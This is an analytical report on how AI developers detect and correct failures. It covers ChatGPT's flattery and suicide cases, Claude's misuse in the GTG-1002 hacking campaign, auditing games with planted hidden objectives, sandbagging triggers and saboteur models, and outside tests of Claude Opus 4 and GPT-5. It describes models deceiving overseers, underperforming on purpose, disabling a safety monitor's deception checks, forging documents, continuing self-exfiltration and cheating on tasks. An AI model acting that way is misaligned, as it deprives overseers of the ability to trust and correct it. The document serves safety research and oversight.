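OpenAI recognised the flattering update as a fault three days after the rollout began. The harm to people in distress has no comparable starting date. Adam Raine's death is a late point to count from, because his conversations with ChatGPT had gone on for months. His parents sued 137 days after he died, and OpenAI published its estimates and the improved results after 199 days. The safeguards that connect warning signs across separate conversations came 13 months after his death.

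The longer delay was only partly a failure to notice. OpenAI knew that people talked to its models about suicide. It already tested how the models answered questions on the subject, and by May 2026 it had worked with mental health experts for more than two years. But in April 2025 it had no launch tests for emotional reliance or delusions, and it lacked adequate tests of long conversations. The length of the detection lag therefore depends on whether recognition means that software flags a message, that an employee worries, or that the company is prepared to delay a release.

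The problems affecting people in distress were also harder to correct. In April, OpenAI could undo the flattering update by returning to a better version, which took a day. But that version was still GPT-4o, the model that several families blame. To make it safer for people in distress, the company had to define good responses, retrain its models, build new tests and add features outside the model, such as parental controls.

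It is also unclear whether the correction reached everyone. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, five months after OpenAI had announced its improvements, and that the chatbot's replies romanticised death. Mathias died in April. The allegations are untested, and even if the court accepts every detail, a single case could not refute an average improvement. But the case came to light in much the same way as the first one. The San Francisco Focal reported that the family went three months without information from the investigation of Mathias's devices. They then found lawyers in the United States and sued in October, almost six months after his death.

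## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out with Claude

Unlike the families who sued OpenAI, people who use a model to commit crimes do not want others to know what happened, so a developer has to look for this kind of misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Its response went through every stage of a feedback loop, but almost all the evidence about how well that worked comes from Anthropic.

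### How a developer watches for misuse

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, automated filters that score requests and responses for signs of a particular kind of misuse. A high score can block an exchange at once or flag it for review. Classifiers are fast and can cover a lot of traffic, but they work best on the kinds of misuse their builders had in mind. They also struggle when a single exchange looks innocent, as it often does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a buyer in Moscow who used Claude to get around European export controls. Each of his requests was mundane, such as a supplier search or a request for a quote.

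Developers therefore also look at what an account does over time. Suppose a classifier mistakenly flags 2% of ordinary requests and catches only 10% of an attacker's, because many steps in an attack resemble legitimate security work. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack. But after 600 requests, an ordinary account has about 12 flags and the attacker's has about 60, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. By then, however, the attacker has already made 600 requests.

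Human investigators then read the flagged activity, look for other accounts with the same operator, and compare their findings with public reporting. One man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, so banning only the first would have achieved little. Some investigations begin with an outside tip. Investigators also search old activity for patterns they have only just learned to recognise.

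When they are confident enough, they ban the accounts, warn victims where they can, and pass technical details to other companies and the authorities. They also use what they learned to write new detection rules, so that they can detect similar operations earlier.

### GTG-1002 from detection to disclosure

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors who abuse AI). The main figures come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter summary that Anthropic published with it:

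| | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Targets | About 30, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Successful intrusions | A "handful" that Anthropic could confirm |
| Work done by the model | 80 to 90% of tactical operations |
| Human decisions | Perhaps 4 to 6 critical ones per hacking campaign |
| Investigation | Ten days |

The hackers chose the targets and built a program that directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and connected it to common security-testing software. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude slowed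 the hackers down by overstating its findings and sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work.

The figure of 80 to 90% leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. As a hypothetical example, if the hackers spent 300 hours on the framework and the attacks then took 100 hours of work, 85 of them done by Claude, Claude did 85% of the work on the attacks but only 21% of the work on the whole project. Klein also gave an estimate that is easier to interpret, which was that the same operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

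During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it expanded its detection systems and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early, and worked on new ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts.

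The bans stopped the hackers from using those accounts, but couldn't remove the hackers from systems they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had handed lasting access to other teams. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so warning the victims may have mattered more than banning the accounts. Anthropic did not say how quickly it sent the warnings or whether the victims removed the intruders.

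How long Anthropic took to detect the hackers is also unknown, because it did not say when their activity began. It wrote only that they went unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The activity therefore lasted more than a few days, though some of it may have happened while Anthropic was investigating.

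Anthropic had some warning of an operation like this. In June 2025 it had identified a hacker who used Claude in break-ins while directing each step himself. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code and the steps the company took against such abuse. What Anthropic learned from these cases did not prevent GTG-1002 from getting into several organisations. It may have helped the company catch the group sooner, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know when the campaign began.

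### What outside researchers doubted

The disclosure drew immediate scepticism. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some researchers and AI practitioners called the report "made up", while others accused Anthropic of overstating what had happened. Anthropic also weakened its case by wrongly claiming in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

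The most practical complaint came from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. That is a reasonable answer for organisations with such agreements, but a chemical manufacturer without one still had no way to check its own logs for signs of the same attackers,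 and independent researchers could not test Anthropic's account.

Researchers also questioned how much the model had added. Beaumont said that the hackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the level of autonomy. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward, but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools and how often people had to step in. Klein accepted part of this criticism when he told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic.

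SC Media noted that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a success rate of roughly 10 to 17%, which could mean that the victims' defences worked or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits. It also said that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

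These criticisms give little reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, which was embarrassing for a company that sells Claude as safe. They cast more doubt on the detailed claims, especially the percentage and the attribution, because Anthropic based both on logs that nobody outside the company could inspect. An external auditor with access to those logs could have checked both claims without publishing anything useful to hackers.

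### Campaigns that nobody noticed

Even a flawless report on GTG-1002 could not show how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed. If a developer catches a share *d* of all campaigns and knows of *k*, the total is about *k*/*d*. Ten known campaigns could mean about 11 in total if the developer catches 90% of them, or 100 if it catches 10%. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This figure is a value for *k*, and a higher one could reflect better detection or more misuse.

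The campaigns that developers catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house. She suspected they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. If she was right, catching them is weak evidence that Anthropic could catch a group that wants to stay hidden.

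Tips from outsiders allow a rough estimate of how many campaigns remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer's own monitoring finds 40 campaigns, outsiders independently find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer then caught half of the campaigns that outsiders found, which suggests a total of 40 × 10 / 5 = 80. The two lists together contain 45, so about 35 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous campaigns are more likely to be on both lists.

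Anthropic's 2026 report does not include enough data for this calculation, but it describes how some investigations began. Two of its nine cases of covert political influence started with tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner provided the tip about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI provided the one about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, so two out of nine can't be used as an estimate of how often its own monitoring misses an operation.

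A developer could measure its detection rate more directly by paying testers to run harmless imitations of such campaigns without telling the investigators, much as government institutes already test safeguards for weaknesses. This would give a value for *d*, but only for the kinds of campaign the testers thought of.

### Speed and coverage in the 2026 reports

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. This makes it harder to doubt that AI can do such work, although the evidence again comes from Anthropic. For several cases, the company now published indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had said were missing from the earlier report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called the new report the company's most detailed account of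 misuse so far.

The cases vary greatly in speed:

| Case | How the misuse developed | What is known about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks |
| French-speaking activist attacking European political groups | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Worked for a month on stolen keys |
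| Platform serving virologists in unsupported regions | Submitted a grant application for risky virus research | A classifier blocked the request; after a ban, the operator returned within days |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Published at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic banned it before it built a real audience |

Monitoring has a good chance of catching the fake news sites in time, because an influence operation takes weeks to find an audience and Anthropic can often see the operators preparing their material. The chance is much lower for a break-in that takes three hours. A ten-day investigation like the one into GTG-1002 can protect the next victim of such an attack, but protecting the first requires a classifier that stops the attack while it is under way. Anthropic rarely reports both when an operation started and when it noticed it, so the durations in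 the table don't show how long detection took.

Coverage is limited because each developer sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom confine themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp.

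Google has an additional source of information because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines Mandiant's cases with observations from Google's Gemini models, so it can include attacks carried out with another company's AI. Google has also reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

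Banning a user also does not disable systems already built with the model's help. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic later banned him, but this did not affect the system, which was already running on local computers with other AI models.

Only one case in Anthropic's report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes the absence of cyberattacks using these models partly to their stronger safeguards. That is plausible, but the report would also show no such attacks if Anthropic had failed to detect them.

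### Learning from a few attacks

After each case, Anthropic adds what it learned to its detection systems, which assumes that a few observed attacks are enough to recognise the next ones. *Rapid Response* (2024), research partly funded by Anthropic, tested this assumption for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The researchers took a few examples of each kind of attack and automatically generated many variants. For one of the defences tested, Guard Fine-tuning, they retrained a filter on the enlarged set. Successful attacks fell substantially, both for the kinds in the examples and for kinds new to the filter, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated variants were important for recognising new kinds of attack.

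The experiment started with a defender who already had examples of the attack. In practice, somebody must first notice the attack, and the researchers said real-time detection needed more work. Their method can shorten the time between recognising an attack and correcting the defence, but not the time it takes to detect the attack, which was unknown in GTG-1002.

Evidence from real use since then is mixed. Anthropic found that its biological classifiers held up well in the areas they were designed for, and that a researcher planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from its weakest models. But in a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. Anthropic has not published figures comparing how much misuse its systems caught before and after the changes that followed GTG-1002, so the main claim of the 2024 experiments still lacks a public test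 outside the laboratory.

Attackers also use feedback loops. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it whenever one did. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

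## Experiments with planted faults: can auditors find them?

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, it may have no serious fault, or they may have missed one. Anthropic likewise cannot count the hacking campaigns it failed to notice. Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is, an exercise called an auditing game. The games run since 2025 give rough figures for how often auditors succeed and which kinds of access help them.

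### A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault that could plausibly arise in ordinary training. Developers often score a model's responses with a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the first model can learn to exploit them, which is a form of reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended).

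Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the researchers invented 52 such errors. According to one of them, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers then did three things:

- They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents, written by a model, that presented all 52 errors as real.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
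- They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The finished model also exploited the other five errors, which it had never practised exploiting. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models rated them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high ratings from reward models.

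Four teams of researchers then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After a period of open-ended work, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours, then asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 behaviours.

The teams had different access, according to a reader's notes on the research paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Only teams 1 and 2 could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal computations into components that people can interpret. Team 4 had only API access, without the weights or the training data.

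When the teams talked with the model, they noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model explained with a vague culinary reason. Asked to rate its own personality, it scored itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they began with a supposed private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued the note by naming reward models.

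Three teams won, and their breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. Anthropic gives no time limit for the teams. On the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents after 90 minutes by feeding the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the internal components that became active.

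The researchers later found that they hadn't needed the model's internals to find these documents, because an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar to that sentence turned up the same ones. The internals were more useful when an auditor started from a symptom. A search for texts similar to the chocolate omelette recipe produces only more recipes, but the components active while the model wrote it included some associated with errors in reward models. The researchers also showed, by switching those components on and off, that the components caused the chocolate to appear.

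Team 4 failed, and Anthropic concluded that access to the training data had been crucial. But Team 4 lacked both the training data and the weights, so its failure alone does not show which mattered. How the other teams succeeded is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. Four teams are also too few to establish a success rate, since three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

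Black-box methods looked less dependable when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the faulty model from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Two techniques from the original experiment take a model out of its assistant role by having it write the user's next message or complete a text about "the assistant". In that experiment, they revealed something about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. Even the lower rate gives an auditor about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer in 100 attempts. In the rebuilt model, both rates fell almost to zero after the researchers trained it to resist questioning. One internal component still became active when the model exploited the errors, but no auditors took part, so it is unclear whether they would have understood the clue.

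### Agents as auditors

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used agents as auditors. Agents are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like.

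Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and study its internals. Under realistic conditions, it solved the game from Marks's experiment in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, and ten would about 75% of the time. Combining many agents therefore helped about as much as making a few independent attempts. Adding agents that share a blind spot helps little, and the right answer can also get lost among wrong ones when the findings are combined.

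Bricken and Wang's team built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The researchers warned that they had developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate on an unfamiliar fault may be lower than 42%.

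### Fifty-six faulty models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

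After that last step, the models confessed far less often. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the stronger training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. Afterwards, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is generous, since a real auditor who reports ten suspicions leaves the developer to work out which one matters.

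| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus completion of raw text, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the help | 34.5 to 35.0% |
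| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between targets. Across all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger protection. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that tested its auditors only on the easier models would greatly overestimate their ability to find faults.

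Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse because it used them badly. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without help. The adjustments for honesty made some models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Another model cheated on coding tests. Its internal components pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

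White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models and slightly reduced success on those with the stronger protection. Access to training data may explain the apparent conflict with the result of Marks's experiment, since that data was decisive for the human teams and the AuditBench agent had none to search. A more capable agent might also make better use of the models' internals.

The best tools in AuditBench worked without access to the model's weights, but they required control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. A developer reluctant to show outsiders its model's internals could therefore still give them considerably more access than a customer gets, at little risk of theft.

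### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this on tests for dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

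One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. The first, code-named Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. When given a list of objects and asked how many were musical instruments, it gave the correct answer, 11, with the trigger. Without the trigger it answered 8, which looked like an ordinary mistake. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was the indentation in a description of the available tools.

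The other three models were harmless, but the team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives and one switched languages while reasoning. The third was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger, so its weak results seemed like underperformance.

A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They had the weights but could not retrain the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internals. They classified one model out of five correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. The team thought each harmless model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only one fit for release. Relying on the probes would have given somewhat better answers, but the probes also raised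 false alarms, and the team did not trust them.

In a second phase, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. A single correct example of a task was enough to restore Cedar's full performance. This works because the model already has the skill and training only has to stop it from underperforming. One example would rarely be enough to teach a model a new skill.

Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. The team ran out of time to retrain Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis indicated that this would have exposed the sandbagging. Retraining also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use such retraining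 to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

### A trial of Anthropic's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work for Anthropic, but not to escape detection, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, got it running again by making it ignore all signs of deception.

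An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but that evidence was lost in the summary and did not raise the average scores, much as harm to a few users barely changes the result of an A/B test. Bowman caught those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

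This result is encouraging for developers that have a person read the worst transcripts, and it shows that such an audit can take hours rather than weeks. But Bowman was an experienced insider using his company's own tools, and the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the result is only weak evidence of how an outsider would do against the kind of concealment in AuditBench.

### What a clean audit is worth

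The detection rates can be used to estimate how likely a model is to have a serious fault after a clean audit. Suppose that 20% of models, or 200 of every 1,000, have such a fault and that auditors never raise a false alarm. An auditor who finds 42% of faults catches 84 and misses 116. The other 800 models also pass, so 916 get a clean result, and 116 of those, or 12.7%, have the fault. An auditor who finds 75% misses 50, so 50 of the 850 models that pass, or 5.9%, have the fault.

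In general, if *p* is the probability of a fault before the audit and *d* is the share of faults the auditor finds, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Applied to the experiments, with *p* at 20%, this gives:

| Auditor | Share of faults found | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator agent, game from Marks's experiment | 13% | 17.9% |
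| AuditBench agent, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| AuditBench agent, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Many investigator agents combined | 42% | 12.7% |
| AuditBench agent, best tool | 58% | 9.5% |
| Human teams in Marks's experiment | 75% | 5.9% |

The 20% figure is an assumption, and the final probability depends heavily on it. If only 1% of models have the fault, a clean result from the auditor who finds 42% lowers the probability to about 0.6%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage the fault could do.

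A second audit helps if it can find what the first one missed. If two independent auditors each detect 42% of faults and neither finds one in a model, the probability that the model has a fault falls from 20% to 7.8%. If they have the same blind spots, it falls only to 12.7%, the same as after one audit. This is a reason to combine different methods, even when one of them has a worse average. In AuditBench, the agent with Petri transcripts did worse overall than the agent with chat alone, but it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for the chat-only agent.

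False alarms make both alarms and clean results less useful. Suppose the auditor who finds 42% of faults also reports a fault in 30% of sound models. Of the 1,000 models, the auditor then flags 84 faulty and 240 sound ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms are correct. Fewer sound models pass, so 17.2% of all the models that pass have the fault.

### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these figures come from faults that researchers planted, and natural faults may be easier or harder to find. Several features of the experiments made the auditors' work easier. In the game from Marks's experiment, a few documents explained everything wrong with the model, and Anthropic cautions that auditors cannot count on this in real cases. For example, OpenAI traced the flattery in its April 2025 ChatGPT update to several changes that had each looked beneficial, and no single document would have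 revealed it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, while a natural fault may be more diffuse.

Other features of the experiments made auditing harder. Researchers trained most of the faulty models to withstand questioning, which a developer would not normally do. The models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment also sandbagged directly, without needing to reason about it first. A model that decided to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to bring out its abilities.

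There is some evidence that the methods also work on faults nobody planted. The agent that searches for anything worrying found several unexpected behaviours in Claude 4 models, including a drift into spiritual talk that Bricken and colleagues call the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The agent can therefore find natural oddities, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody has a full list of them. Treutlein and colleagues also left evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, for future experiments.

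Telling auditors that a fault exists probably raises the detection rate. In Marks's experiment and in AuditBench, every model had a fault and the auditors knew it, so they had good reason to keep looking and to treat any oddity as a clue. Marks's organisers also gave the auditors a symptom. In a real audit, an auditor who has found nothing after two weeks has to decide whether to continue for a third, and the client may hope to hear that the model is fine.

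An auditor who expects a fault may see one where there is none, and an experiment can measure how often this happens only if it includes harmless models. The auditors at first accused all three harmless models in Taylor's final game and neither of the two in Treutlein's trial. Five models are too few to estimate a general rate of false alarms.

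## Outside tests before release: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

The organisers of an auditing game know which models are faulty, so they can score the auditors afterwards. When outsiders test a real model before its release, nobody knows all its faults, and the developer decides which version they test, for how long and with what information. Two tests from 2025 show how much depends on those decisions. Apollo Research found alarming behaviour in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic changed before release. METR assessed the dangers of OpenAI's GPT-5, relying partly on OpenAI's assurances about facts that its own tests could not reveal.

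### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Anthropic contracted it to test an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In its tests, Apollo puts a model in situations where deceiving the people in charge would help it reach a goal, and records what it does.

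According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic published in the system card, the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept it up when questioned. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. It could also deliberately underperform when a high score would have led to its withdrawal. Apollo thought the worms, forgeries and notes would probably have failed in practice, and that the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

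Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's findings largely, though not entirely, to the checkpoint's excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Some used obviously invented names, such as "SocialMedia Co." These features make the absolute risk uncertain, but they do not explain why the checkpoint did so much worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, a difference Anthropic called highly concerning.

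Apollo ran its tests before Anthropic had corrected the model's excessive obedience. Anthropic then trained the model further and released it without results from the same tests on the final version. It believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use, based on similar scenarios it ran with its own automated auditing agent. Apollo had helped to establish the problem, but only Anthropic checked the correction before release.

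The correction was also incomplete. If Claude Opus 4 was led to believe it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic thought this came from the same excessive deference. It wrote that it had added targeted training so late that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". It did not consider this an immediate threat, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them. Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal in any of its tests.

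A fault this conspicuous can hide others. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that testers may blame obedience to the system prompt for behaviour that has another cause, and that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first. The second point seems right, since the first assessment described a model that Anthropic never released. OpenAI ran scheming tests on the final version that summer, and by September Apollo had found covert behaviour, such as lying or sabotaging useful work, in a group of models that included it. In October, when customers had already been using Claude Opus 4 for months, METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In that report, Anthropic estimated a very low but not fully negligible risk that its deployed models' own misaligned actions would contribute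 to a later catastrophe.

Testing early gives a developer time to fix what outsiders find, but the results may no longer apply to the released model. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time for fixes. OpenAI did both for its o3 model, giving outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

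### METR and GPT-5

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, received GPT-5 about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the aim as assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control from GPT-5 or near-future models. This is broader than testing whether the model could do one dangerous thing, such as write a virus.

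METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a time horizon of a few hours is unlikely to manage a project that would take experts months. But a short time horizon is reassuring only if the test captured the model's full ability. METR therefore used AI to review GPT-5's chain of thought. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating on the tasks.

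According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early checkpoints and selected results from its own tests. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, and those working on cybersecurity and biology could also test versions without safeguards.

METR also needed information that testing could not supply. If a developer has penalised a model in training for incriminating thoughts, the absence of such thoughts from its chain of thought is little reassurance. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. In a later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained that many of its checks relied on such assurances, including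 the check that it had not missed any tool or technique that would bring out more of the model's ability. METR was therefore depending on the company whose product it was examining, although a company that gives a false assurance takes a considerable risk, since an employee might expose it.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. According to excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with testers, testers must get written approval before they publish. Everything a model produces before its release is confidential, as is any work testers base on those outputs.

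METR, which takes no payment for such work, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for secrets, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

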